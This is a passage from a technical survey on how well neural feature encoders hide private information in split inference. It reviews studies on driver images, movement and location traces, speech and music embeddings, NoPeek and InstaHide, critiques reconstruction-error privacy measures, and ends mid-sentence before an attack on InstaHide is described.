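The experiments compared the encoder with four alternatives. An ordinary encoder trained only for the task was the reference for accuracy. Two others used no encoder and added noise to the raw data, one using Laplace noise at nine strengths and the other using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40. The last compressed the ordinary encoder's features and then added Laplace noise. Task accuracy under the three noise methods ranged from 12.8% to 96.7%.

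For noisy raw data, the reported privacy error is the distance between the noisy input and the clean one, with no attempt by an attacker to remove the noise. If pixels run from 0 to 255, Gaussian noise of that strength leaves an image at about 16 dB. In a flat area, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts the squared error ninefold. The comparison therefore overstates how private the noisy images are, which favours the rival methods. Even so, Liu and colleagues say only that their encoder has the best overall trade-off, and it does not beat every alternative on both accuracy and privacy.

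They summarise the trade-off in a single score, which is 0.4 times the task accuracy, plus 0.3 times the percentage of failed attribute guesses, minus 0.3 times the logarithm of the reconstruction error. The last minus sign is probably a mistake, because it lowers the score when the error grows, even though a larger error means more privacy. The sign has little effect because the first two terms use percentages, while the error is a small number. For the driver app described next, the two percentages contribute 62.7 points and the error, which is the general measure of privacy, contributes 0.05.

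To test the finished encoder, Liu and colleagues trained a separate set of attackers on its output. To infer the private attribute, they combined several classifiers of different designs. To reconstruct the input, they tried several decoders, including one that mirrored the encoder layer by layer, and kept the one with the lowest error. In their plots, the new attackers did about as well as the adversaries from training.

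### The driver app

As a case study, Liu and colleagues used an Android app that recognises driver behaviour. The user wants the app to detect whether the driver is distracted without identifying the driver, and would also like to hide attributes such as race and car model. They made a sequence of 80 test images of 10 drivers and sent the app either the raw images, features from an ordinary encoder, or features from their own encoder.

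| Sent to the app | Behaviour recognised | Driver identified | Reconstruction error (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 98.2% | 93.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary features | 96.1% | 65.6% | 0.035 |
| Features of the trained encoder | 99.1% | 23.1% | 0.163 |

The strongest result is the fall in identification from 93.6% to 23.1%. That is still above chance, which is about 4% for 26 equally common drivers and 10% for an attacker who knows which ten drivers are in the sequence. The rise in task accuracy from 98.2% to 99.1% is less than one image in 80.

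Liu and colleagues also found gains in accuracy on other tasks, which they attribute to training the encoder to hide the background, since backgrounds can be misleading. A road helps a classifier recognise a bus but misleads it when a sailboat is travelling on a trailer. Their reconstructed photos of buses fit this explanation, because the bus stayed visible while the road behind it blurred. These features would therefore offer little protection to somebody who wanted to hide the bus.

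They conclude that the encoder improves the app's accuracy "with quantified privacy guarantees". The error column can't support this claim. They describe it as the logarithm of the error, but raw images, which have zero error, score 0 instead of minus infinity. Perhaps they added 1 to each error first. With natural logarithms, the errors would then be about 0.036 for ordinary features and 0.177 for the trained encoder, a fivefold difference. If the entries are plain natural logarithms, the errors are 1.036 and 1.177, a difference of only 14%.

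The column is even harder to interpret without the error of a baseline guess. Suppose the fivefold reading is right and 0.177 is the average error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average image gives an error of about 0.06 for varied photos, and pictures of people at the wheel vary less. The decoder would then have done about three times worse than an attacker who ignored the features. On another scale, 0.177 could be a small fraction of the baseline error, and the reconstructions could be quite good.

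Even on a known scale, the error would measure only how well particular decoders reconstruct the input. It would not be a guarantee like the bound that Maeng and colleagues derive for noisy features.

### How an encoder can raise the error and hide nothing

An encoder trained against a decoder can make the decoder fail without removing any information about the input. For example, the input might be a single number $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The encoder sends $z = x$, and the decoder learns to return $z$, with no error. If the encoder then switches to $z = 1 - x$, the decoder still returns $z$, and its average squared error rises to 1/3, four times the 1/12 that an attacker gets by always guessing 0.5. But $z$ still determines $x$ exactly. A decoder trained on new pairs of $x$ and $z$ will soon return $1 - z$, again with no error, but by then the encoder can switch back.

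A decoder can always ignore the features and return the average input, so a fully trained decoder never does worse than that baseline. Similarly, a fully trained classifier of 26 equally common drivers never has an average cross-entropy above $\ln 26$, or about 3.26. If the errors rise above these limits during training, the adversaries have not kept up with the encoder. The encoder can still lower the combined loss by pushing the errors higher, because $-C_{\text{rec}}$ and $-C_{\text{attr}}$ have no lower limit.

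The attackers that Liu and colleagues trained separately partly address this objection. They learned from the finished encoder, which was now fixed, so a trick as simple as the flip would have failed against them. Liu and colleagues report that these attackers did no better than the adversaries from training, which is good evidence that the encoder had not merely changed faster than those adversaries could adapt.

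The check leaves out some kinds of attacker, though. The reconstructors were all one-pass decoders, although anyone with the phone has the encoder's weights and could search for an input that produces matching features. None of them used a pretrained image generator. The attribute classifiers were all variations on a simple network with fully connected layers. If the information survives in a form that such networks use badly, both the adversaries from training and the new attackers will miss it.

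Training an encoder against a weak decoder can fail even when the decoder's training keeps pace with the encoder's. In *ResSFL*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of small photos against decoders of increasing size. The smallest needs 3.6 million operations per image and the largest 76.2 million, over three times as many as the device's own layers. An encoder trained against the smallest decoder resisted attacks poorly, because that decoder reconstructed images so badly from the start that the encoder learned little from it. Training against the largest decoder gave much better resistance but markedly reduced task accuracy, until Li and colleagues also narrowed the encoder's output with a bottleneck.

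Li and colleagues then attacked their finished encoder with both a simple decoder and the best they had. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the MSE was 0.072 with the simple decoder and 0.050 with the best. A flat patch of the average colour would give an MSE of about 0.07. A developer who tested only the simple decoder would therefore have concluded that the features revealed nothing, but the best decoder recovered more than a quarter of the variation. Without the defence the MSE was 0.005, so the encoder still hid a great deal, and it lowered task accuracy by one percentage point.

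Attribute classifiers have the same weakness. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, with an adversary that tried to predict the author's race, inferred from dialect and location, from the features. The data was balanced, so chance was 50%. After 50 rounds of training the adversary was at 49.0%, so the features seemed to hold no information about race. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the frozen features, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the training. Without any adversary the figure was 64.5%, so the training had removed only some of the information. New classifiers also outperformed the adversary for age and gender. Using larger adversaries, giving the adversary more weight and using several adversaries at once all helped, but none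 removed everything, and Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on the method.

Later work has found the same leak in other data. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that an attribute seemed to fade from the features during adversarial training, yet logistic regression, a simple classifier, still recovered a considerable amount of it. The suggested causes are an adversary that is too small and an attribute that correlates with the task, which the encoder cannot discard without losing accuracy. *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder* (2022) tested a defence trained against a stand-in attacker and found that it failed against the real one. People could tell a person's gender from images reconstructed despite this defence more than 90% of the time.

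A driver-identification classifier can only choose among drivers it was trained on, so the test only covers recognising known people. An attacker may also want to tell whether two recordings come from the same unknown person. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, tested both kinds of attack for speech recognition, using an encoder on the device and an adversary trained to name the speaker.

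Speaker identification among 251 known voices fell from 46.3% with an ordinary encoder to 2.5% with the strongest adversarial training. Srivastava and colleagues kept training the adversary after freezing the encoder, so the low figure was not due to the adversary having too little time to adapt. They then tested new voices with a standard speaker verification system, which compares two recordings. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects true speakers. Chance is 50%. The rate fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, so unknown speakers became slightly easier to tell apart, and the encoder's protection was limited to the kind of classifier and the group of speakers it was trained on.

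### Movement records with little distortion

Movement data can reveal more than the activity an app needs to detect. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation*, point out that Android lets apps read motion sensors more than 200 times a second without asking the user. A smartwatch worn to detect an elderly person's falls also records hand movements, which can expose passwords as the wearer types them. The way a person moves can also reveal their age and gender.

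Several defences alter sensor records to hide a chosen attribute, and send the altered records in place of the originals. In *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences*, Malekzadeh and Cavallaro (2018) trained a classifier to recognise activity and gender, froze it, and then trained a second network to alter the records. This network was trained to bring the classifier's gender prediction to 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty. This target avoids one problem with maximising the classifier's error, which is that reversing the predictions of a binary classifier that is always wrong gives the right answer every time.

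On MotionSense, a set of movement records from 24 people's phones, gender recognition fell from 95.2% to 49.3%, while activity recognition fell only from 95.1% to 93.7%. A frozen classifier is the easiest kind to defeat, so Malekzadeh and Cavallaro also trained a classifier on the altered records. It easily learned to recognise activities but learned almost nothing useful about gender.

In this literature, an attacker who trains on altered data performs a re-identification attack. In *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (2020), the attacker collects sensor data with known private labels, trains a model, and uses it to recover the private attribute from data that others send. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the defence and can run labelled data through it, which makes this an adapted attacker. *CLOAK* (2025) tested its defence against such an attack on MotionSense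 with two kinds of network. The stronger network identified the private attribute from raw data with more than 93% accuracy. On altered data it reached 57%, three points more than the weaker one.

*DySan* (Boutet, Frindel and colleagues, 2020) also trains against a gender classifier, but its loss penalises distance from the original record, whereas that of Liu and colleagues rewards it. The penalty is there so that apps can still count steps and compute other statistics from the altered record. Gender recognition fell from 98% to 57%, and activity recognition from 95% to 92%. Because the altered records stay close to the originals, they would count as barely protected if judged by reconstruction error. That error does not measure gender privacy here, because the information about gender took up only a small part of the signal.

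### Location traces

Zhan and Haddadi (2022) applied the four-part design to location traces in *Privacy-Aware Adversarial Network in Human Mobility Prediction*, calling it Mo-PAE. A trace is a sequence of ten records, each with a time and a place. The encoder reads it with an LSTM, a type of network for sequences. The task is to predict the next place, the attribute classifier names the user, and the reconstructor rebuilds the trace. As evidence that traces need protection, they cite earlier research in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people.

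They measure the reconstructor's error as a Euclidean distance and a Manhattan distance. The Euclidean one is

$$\mathrm{Euc} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - x'_i)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of records. Zhan and Haddadi caution that both distances have limited ability to show the quality of the reconstruction. The formula has another weakness, because the division by $N$ stands outside the square root. If every record is off by the same amount $e$, the distance is $e/\sqrt{N}$, so a test set four times as large halves the distance without any change in the reconstructions. Distances from different datasets are therefore not comparable. They also do not report the distance for a baseline guess, such as the average position in the city.

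They trained one version with equal weights and another with a weight of 0.8 on the task and 0.1 on each adversary. They compared both with separate networks trained for each job without any defence. Each cell below gives the Euclidean distance, then the share of traces whose user the classifier named correctly, worked out from the relative declines they report.

| Dataset | No defence | Equal weights | Weight of 0.8 on the task |
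|---|---|---|---|
| MDC, Lausanne (143 users) | 0.0000 / 92% | 0.0025 / 28% | 0.0697 / 32% |
| Priva'Mov, Lyon (58 users) | 0.0003 / 56% | 0.0009 / 41% | 0.2347 / 37% |
| GeoLife, Beijing (145 users) | 0.0008 / 66% | 0.0006 / 30% | 0.4351 / 29% |
| FourSquare, New York (466 users) | 0.0052 / 88% | 0.0060 / 41% | 0.7985 / 43% |

The error did not track re-identification. Moving from equal weights to the task-heavy version raised the distance 28-fold on MDC and more than a hundredfold on the other three datasets. Re-identification rose slightly on MDC and FourSquare, hardly changed on GeoLife, and fell slightly on Priva'Mov. The rival methods show the same mismatch. On FourSquare, a generator of synthetic traces had a distance of 1.43 and cut re-identification by 52%, while a method that adds noise to each location had a distance of 0.58 and cut it by 77%. The two measures agreed on MDC and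 GeoLife, where the noise method had both the largest distance and the largest cut in re-identification, but there it also lost about 97% of the accuracy in predicting the next place.

The equal-weights results on FourSquare also suggest that the encoder made its classifier less accurate without removing the information that identifies the user. Traces reconstructed from its features were at a distance of 0.0060 from the originals, almost as close as the 0.0052 of a network trained only to reconstruct. An attacker could therefore rebuild the trace and give it to a classifier trained on raw traces, which identifies the right user 88% of the time. If the distance captures what matters in a trace, this attack should be right nearly 88% of the time, about twice the reported 41%. Liu and colleagues had trained new adversaries on the finished encoder, but Zhan and Haddadi scored privacy only with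 the adversaries built into the network. Even 41% is high for 466 users, since a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time if all users were equally common.

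## Speech and music recovered from audio features

A speech recording contains both a person's words and their voice, and features can lose one while keeping the other. An error computed value by value, like the one Liu and colleagues used for their UbiSound clips, cannot show which was recovered. It also penalises timing shifts that nobody can hear. A pure 440 Hz tone repeats every 2.3 milliseconds, so delaying it by half that time turns every peak into a trough. The delayed tone sounds the same, but its squared error against the original is four times that of silence, so an empty recording would score better than the right note. Researchers who attack audio features therefore mostly measure what a speech recogniser, a classifier or a catalogue search can still extract from the reconstruction.

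Many audio encoders first convert the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, which records how much energy each band of frequencies has in each short slice of time, on a logarithmic scale. The conversion drops the phase, the exact timing of the peaks and troughs. An attacker who recovers the spectrogram can estimate a phase that fits it, for instance with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which alternates between waveform and spectrogram until the two roughly agree. Losing the original phase hardly affects how well speech can be recognised. Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, ran the speech recogniser Whisper on read English, and it recovered 94.5% of the words from the clean recordings and 94.3% from recordings that Griffin-Lim had rebuilt from spectrograms.

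### Words from the layers of a speech network

A search like the one Mahendran and Vedaldi ran on photos also works on speech. *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017) describes waveforms reconstructed from single layers of a speech recogniser. Waveforms from shallow layers were intelligible, and a listener could clearly identify the speaker. Quality fell with depth, but many traits of the voice remained up to the fully connected layers, and a listener could still tell the speaker's gender from the deep layer C9.

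A second test in the same work used speaker vectors, lists of numbers that summarise a voice. On the original recordings, matching each vector to its nearest neighbour identified the speakers almost perfectly. The vectors of the reconstructions became closer together as the layers got deeper, until all speakers lay near one point. The paper concludes that the recogniser's features depend less and less on the speaker, which a recogniser needs in order to work for everybody. As with the image attacks, the same convergence could occur because the search for a reconstruction works less well on deeper layers.

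Comanducci, Bestagini and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing Speech from CNN Embeddings*, took the position of a black-box attacker and worked with two convolutional architectures trained for six classification tasks. They judged the recovered speech by running an off-the-shelf recogniser on it and computing the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words actually spoken and $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the recogniser replaced, dropped and added. The reconstructions kept the content of the speech whenever the features came from before the fully connected layers. This is the same boundary at which the image attacks on AlexNet and LeNet suddenly got worse.

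Word error rate measures how accurately a reconstruction reproduces the words and ignores the speaker's voice, so a reconstruction that captures the voice but garbles the words scores very badly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later took a generative approach in *InverCRS*, an inversion attack on audio recognition systems that use split inference.

### A sensor that drops the words and keeps the voice

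Chae and Son measured words and voice separately on the same features. They studied a sensor that detects whether a room is in use. Ordinary motion sensors turn off the lights on people who sit still and read, but a microphone could pick up the sound of typing or a page turning. To avoid sending speech, the device uses a small network to reduce each second of sound to 32 numbers, which it sends to a server. The network was trained to recognise 16 kinds of office sound, from coughs to printers.

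The attacker holds the transmitted numbers and knows the encoder. To recover words, Chae and Son trained a decoder on 2,703 utterances by 40 speakers. It maps the features to a log-mel spectrogram, Griffin-Lim turns that into sound, and Whisper transcribes the result. The word error rate would mislead here, because Whisper invents long transcripts when it hears noise. If somebody says five words and the recogniser makes up twelve others, the rate is 240%. They therefore counted the share of spoken words that the transcript contains in the right order, ignoring additions:

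$$R = \frac{\sum_u \mathrm{LCS}(w_u, \hat{w}_u)}{\sum_u |w_u|}.$$

For utterance $u$, LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence of the true words $w_u$ and the recognised words $\hat{w}_u$. A long invented transcript can match a few words such as "the" by chance, so a score of 1% may mean that none of the speech was recovered.

In one study, researchers tried to identify speakers directly from audio features, without reconstructing the audio. They trained a classifier on labelled features from 40 people to predict who was speaking in new utterances, a task where chance accuracy is 2.5%. They also trained a similar classifier to predict the speaker's sex, where always guessing the more common sex is right 53.0% of the time.

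| What the device sends | Values per second | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrogram | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| Mean and spread of each frequency band | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| Loudness curve | 80 | 0.9% | 22.4% | 55.8% |
| Encoder | 32 | 0.9% | 76.8% | 81.9% |
| Encoder, background level removed | 32 | 0.7% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
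| The same, trained against a speaker classifier | 32 | 0.5% | 55.3% | 60.1% |
| Smaller encoder, background level removed | 8 | 0.1% | 46.6% | 66.7% |
| The same, trained against a speaker classifier | 8 | 0.2% | 33.6% | 85.5% |

A developer who tested only reconstruction would have approved the features in every row but the first. Those in the second row reveal the speaker almost as reliably as the full spectrogram. Chae and Son suggest that pitch range and timbre survive averaging over a second because they stay much the same throughout an utterance, while the fast changes that make up words are lost.

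The loudness curve had the highest STOI, a standard score for how intelligible recovered speech is, of the compressed representations. It scored 0.44 against 0.37 to 0.39 for the others, so by this measure it leaked most. However, speakers were identified from it least often. It was also the worst at the sensor's job of detecting human sounds, with an AUC of 0.62 on real office recordings against 0.87 for the encoder with the background level removed. AUC is the chance that a second with a human sound gets a higher score than one without, so random guessing gives 0.5.

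Training the 8-number encoder against a speaker classifier lowered identification from 46.6% to 33.6% but raised the accuracy of predicting the speaker's sex from 66.7% to 85.5%. The training rewarded the encoder for hiding the speaker's identity but not their sex.

It is less certain that the words are lost. People speak two or three words a second, and picking one word out of 50,000 takes at most 16 bits, so a transcript needs fewer than 50 bits a second. The features for each second are 32 numbers stored at 32 bits each, which can hold 1,024 bits. But the encoder's last step takes the mean and the maximum over each second, which destroys much of the order of the sounds. Chae and Son say that their decoder and recogniser failed but that another attacker might succeed. An obvious method to try is a recogniser trained to go straight from the features to text, since an attacker who wants the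 words doesn't need the sound.

The speaker identification figures probably overstate the risk, because the speech was clean and recorded close to the mouth, and the attacker had labelled samples of every candidate. Chae and Son did not test voices recorded from across a noisy room, and they advise treating the transmitted data as able to identify speakers until someone does.

### One sound generator for four encoders

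Music demands more detail than a transcript does, because a copy of a recording has to get pitch, rhythm and timbre right together. Licences also often stop researchers from sharing recordings, and they share features instead. Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, tested how much of a five-second clip such features still contain. They chose four encoders with different training:

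- VGGish and ConvNeXt are classifiers of sounds. VGGish gives 128 numbers for roughly each second. ConvNeXt gives a vector about every third of a second at each of seven frequency positions, which the audit used both averaged ("pooled") and kept apart.
- CLAP learned to match sounds with written descriptions. It gives one vector of 512 numbers for whatever clip it receives, so the audit fed it the five seconds whole and then second by second.
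- EnCodec is an audio compressor, trained to reproduce its input. It served as a check that the decoder could use detailed features if it had them.

The decoder for all four is Stable Audio Open, a pretrained model that normally generates sound from a text prompt. A fixed autoencoder compresses five seconds of stereo sound from 441,000 values to about 108 time steps of 64 numbers each, and can convert them back to sound. A diffusion transformer generates this compressed form by starting from random numbers and removing noise in 150 steps.

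To train that network, Glytsos and McFee mixed the compressed version $z_0$ of a real clip with random noise $\epsilon$ and asked for a combination $v$ of the two:

$$z_\tau = \alpha z_0 + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad v = \alpha\epsilon - \sigma z_0, \qquad \alpha^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.$$

The clean clip can be computed from $z_\tau$ and $v$, because $\alpha z_\tau - \sigma v = z_0$. The network is trained with squared error, the same loss that made the one-pass image decoders blur. A generator avoids the blur by estimating the clip repeatedly. Its first estimate is an average of all the clips that fit the features, but each later estimate starts from a partly cleaned clip that is already closer to one of them, so the process ends with a single plausible clip with sharp detail.

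In the original model, a text prompt steers the generator. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors with 768 numbers each. For each time step of the unfinished clip, the transformer takes in a mix of these vectors weighted by their relevance to that step, an operation called cross-attention. Glytsos and McFee replaced the text vectors with the audio features, using a learned linear layer to convert each feature vector to 768 numbers. They initialized this layer close to zero so that the unfamiliar input would not disturb the generator at first.

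They also told the generator which features belong to which moment. The relevance score of feature vector $j$ for time step $i$ became

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b\big(|t_i - s_j|\big),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ computed from the time step and the feature, $t_i$ and $s_j$ are their positions in the clip, and $b$ is a learned adjustment for the gap between them. The generator ignored features more than a fifth of the clip away, which is one second.

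Each version of the features got its own copy of the generator, fine-tuned for about 36 hours on four GPUs. The training data were 219,810 tracks from the Million Song Dataset, and the test used 26,367 tracks by artists not in the training set. In split-inference terms, this is a black-box attacker with a very large supply of feature-audio pairs from the same source as the target data.

### Comparing two clips

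The audit used four measures. The spectrogram distance compares how the energy of the two clips is spread over frequency and time, and a lower distance means a closer match. It ignores phase, so the delayed tone would score well. The comparison is repeated with windows of several lengths, because a longer window shows frequency in finer detail but timing in less. At 44,100 samples a second, a window of 2,048 samples separates frequencies about 22 Hz apart but blurs events within 46 milliseconds. A window of 256 samples locates a drum hit to within 6 milliseconds but blurs frequencies within 172 Hz.

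The second measure is similarity in the generator's latent space. The autoencoder compresses the source clip and its reconstruction, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the results, where 1 means the same direction. As a baseline for unrelated music, Glytsos and McFee scored 200,000 random pairs of different clips. Most reconstructions scored higher against their source than the random pairs did.

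A measure that uses the same network as the attack can be misleading. Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition*, searched for sounds that a speaker recogniser would assign to a chosen person from its training data. The recogniser identified up to 90% of them as the right speaker, but they did not sound close to that speaker and did not always sound like speech. The problem is milder in the music audit because its generator was not trained to fool the autoencoder. Still, the autoencoder can miss differences between two clips and compress them to similar numbers.

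Retrieval tests whether a reconstruction can be matched to its source clip. For each reconstruction, a program ranks all 26,367 real test clips by their similarity to it and checks whether the true source ranks first or in the top ten. A random ranking would put the source first with a probability of 0.00004.

The last measure uses MusicNN, a network that labels music, to pick the ten most fitting tags for each clip. The score is the share of tags that the original and the reconstruction have in common.

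| Features | Values per clip | Spectrogram distance | Similarity in generator's space | Source ranked first | Source in first ten | Tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 768–896 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.733 |
| CLAP, whole clip | 512 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.751 |
| CLAP, each second | 2,560 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.771 |
| ConvNeXt, pooled | about 13,000 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.094 | 0.201 | 0.799 |
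| ConvNeXt, unpooled | about 90,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.352 | 0.539 | 0.812 |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.847 |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

### What the scores say about leakage

VGGish's features led back to the right clip for only about 105 of 26,367 clips, though that is about 100 times as often as guessing. The tag overlap of 0.733 looks far more alarming. Glytsos and McFee attribute the gap to the difference between recovering musical content and recovering a particular recording. A reconstruction from VGGish or CLAP can miss the exact notes and timing but keep the texture of the sound and the mix of instruments.

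The paper gives no baseline for the tag score, and without one the score can't be called evidence of a leak. If MusicNN picked ten of its 50 tags at random for each clip, two unrelated clips would share two on average, a score of 0.2. Real overlap would be higher because popular tags apply to many clips. The scores also span a narrow range, with all seven rows, from almost unidentifiable to perfectly identifiable, falling between 0.73 and 0.91. Even copies from EnCodec's own decoder, which could always be matched to the right clip, scored only 0.909.

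In the two ConvNeXt rows, the spectrogram distance is 0.18 with or without averaging over the seven frequency positions, but the right clip came first almost four times as often without averaging. Judging privacy by reconstruction error alone would miss this difference. As with a deeper split point, the averaged features cannot leak more than the unaveraged ones to the best possible attacker.

Feature size alone does not explain the ranking. EnCodec's features identified the source two and a half times as often as unpooled ConvNeXt's, even though ConvNeXt sends nearly as many numbers and EnCodec's vectors are quantised, meaning they are chosen from a limited set. EnCodec is trained to preserve the sound, unlike a classifier.

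The two acoustic measures, spectrogram distance and similarity in the generator's space, are only weakly correlated. The magnitude of $r$ was between 0.02 and 0.17, so either measure accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in the other ($0.17^2 \approx 0.03$). The two measures do agree on the encoder averages in the table, so they must disagree mainly on individual clips. A clip with a small spectrogram distance is therefore little more likely than any other to score high on similarity. Either measure may be adequate for ranking encoders, but neither reliably identifies whose recording leaked most.

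Retrieval tests whether a reconstruction leads back to its source, which requires a catalogue that contains the source. An attacker with such a catalogue and the encoder could skip the generator and compare the captured features with those of every clip in the catalogue. An exact match on the same five-second excerpt would identify the source even for VGGish, unless another clip had identical features. VGGish's 0.004 is therefore reassuring only for recordings that the attacker does not already have.

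### How much the decoder missed

Glytsos and McFee acknowledge that a reconstruction may fail because of the limits of their decoder. They chose to build a standard test instead of the strongest attack on each encoder. An attack designed for one encoder might recover more, but it would make the encoders hard to compare.

EnCodec has its own decoder, which can be compared with the shared generator to estimate how much the generator misses. Reconstructions from EnCodec's decoder identified the right clip every time and scored 0.89 on similarity, while those from the generator identified it 89.4% of the time and scored 0.47. For over a tenth of the clips, the generator therefore failed to recover identifying information that the features contained. Part of the gap may come from a scale value that EnCodec's decoder uses and the generator did not receive. VGGish, CLAP and ConvNeXt have no such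 decoder, so it is unknown how far their figures understate what could be recovered. Computing power was limited, and Glytsos and McFee made some design choices, such as the one-second window, by rule of thumb. Their special starting weights and time alignment improved the training loss more clearly than the final scores.

The figures also don't cover speech. Stable Audio Open was trained on instrumental music and sound effects, so Glytsos and McFee removed the vocals from every track before computing the features.

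In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) tested whether features from encoders of the same kind identify a speaker, without reconstructing any audio. The study trained a logistic regression classifier on one two-second sample from each of five people, then used it to identify the speaker in other clips. The classifier was right 72% of the time with features from CLAP, 52% with PANNs and 51% with AST (two other sound classifiers), and 43% with YAMNet, compared with 20% by chance. CLAP's features also had the strongest statistical link to those of a dedicated speaker recogniser, and YAMNet's the weakest.

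In the music audit, CLAP's single vector for a clip was traced to the right recording 0.6% of the time, one of the lowest rates in the table. This result is only loosely comparable with Chhaglani's, because the two studies used different models named CLAP and Chhaglani had only 100 clips. The classifier also identified gender from CLAP's features without error, but the same five people appeared in its training and test clips, so it may have learned their voices rather than gender differences.

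## Defences that hide features, tested again with a better decoder

EnCodec has its own decoder, so Glytsos and McFee could tell that their sound generator missed information in EnCodec's features. Designers of defences rarely have a decoder like that to compare against. They train a decoder on the protected features, get a large error and report it as protection. In several cases, other researchers later built a decoder suited to the defence and recovered much of the information it was meant to hide.

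### NoPeek and distance correlation

Training an encoder against a decoder, as in the *Privacy Adversarial Network*, means balancing several networks at once. *NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the decoder with a formula for distance correlation, which measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. It trains the encoder to lower the distance correlation between raw inputs and features.

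To compute it for a batch of $n$ inputs, take the distance $a_{ij}$ between every two inputs and the distance $b_{ij}$ between their features. Then centre each table of distances, by subtracting the means of the entry's row and column and adding the mean of the whole table:

$$A_{ij} = a_{ij} - \bar{a}_{i\cdot} - \bar{a}_{\cdot j} + \bar{a}.$$

The same step turns $b_{ij}$ into $B_{ij}$, and the distance correlation is

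$$\mathrm{dCor}(X,Z) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}}.$$

It equals 1 when the distances between features are proportional to the distances between inputs. With unlimited samples, it equals 0 only when the features contain no information about the inputs. The training loss adds it to the usual cross-entropy $H$ between the true labels $Y$ and the predictions $T(Z)$:

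$$L = \alpha_1 \, \mathrm{dCor}(X,Z) + \alpha_2 \, H\big(Y, T(Z)\big).$$

A larger $\alpha_1$ gives more privacy but lowers accuracy. A network leaks most before this loss has taken effect, so the device first lowers the distance correlation without contacting the server.

In the experiments, the distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. But a value between 0 and 1 does not measure how well an attacker can invert the features. Suppose an encoder replaces each of 1,000 brightness levels with another, following a fixed random table. The distance correlation across the levels is about 0.05, yet anyone with the table can recover every level exactly. A trained network is unlikely to produce such a table, but it can store information in ways that distances between inputs do not reflect.

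Vepakomma and colleagues therefore also attacked their features. On CIFAR-10 they trained one ResNet-18 classifier with the extra loss term and one without, and took the features from a middle layer. Their decoder used transposed convolutions, which enlarge a feature map step by step. They trained it on the features of 9,000 images and used it to reconstruct another 1,000. They show the CIFAR-10 result only as pictures, explaining that the low resolution makes numerical results hard to report. The decoder produced imperfect but related images from the ordinary classifier's features, and nothing meaningful from NoPeek's. On photos of faces, the reconstructions from NoPeek's features tended towards the average face. That is the baseline guess, so the decoder may simply have failed to use the features. Vepakomma and colleagues acknowledge that better decoder designs and losses may exist, and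 say they wanted only to compare two ways of training fairly, using a reasonable decoder.

Some members of the same group later built a platform for stronger tests, described in *SIMBA* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). They tested several ways of obscuring features against several reconstruction methods, which differ in what the attacker knows beforehand, and released a dataset of obscured features for others to attack. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyFace*, summarise that benchmark as showing that attackers can reconstruct leaked features with "nontrivial fidelity". Wizwand's leaderboard *Privacy Evaluation on ChestMNIST* (2026) lists an SSIM of 0.691 for chest X-rays reconstructed under NoPeek, against 0.722 without a defence. That would mean NoPeek gives almost no protection, but the entry does not describe the decoder, so it is weak evidence.

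### InstaHide and the sign of a pixel

Carlini and co-authors have broken two schemes meant to protect training images. In both, the owner publishes encoded images that anyone can use to train a classifier. The attacker faces the same problem as in split inference, but has a whole collection of encodings to study.

Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed InstaHide in 2020, and it won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. It blends two private images $x_1, x_2$ with $k-2$ public photos $p$, using random weights $\lambda$ that add up to 1, and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random:

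$$e = \sigma \circ \Big(\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \sum_{i=3}^{k} \lambda_i \, p_{i-2}\Big), \qquad \sigma \in \{-1,1\}^d.$$

Its designers claimed that breaking it takes computation proportional to $|P|^k$, where $|P|$ is the number of public photos, and recommended a $k$ of at least 4.

Pixel values here lie between −1 and 1, and the flips leave 0.4 unchanged or turn it into −0.4 with equal odds. The encoded value is then uncorrelated with the original, so the best linear decoder does no better than the baseline guess. But the absolute value is 0.4 either way, so the flips hide only whether the original value was positive or negative.

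In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), Carlini, Deng and colleagues started from that observation. Their attack also relied on InstaHide encoding every private image many times, with different partners, because a classifier needs the variety to train well. It had five steps:

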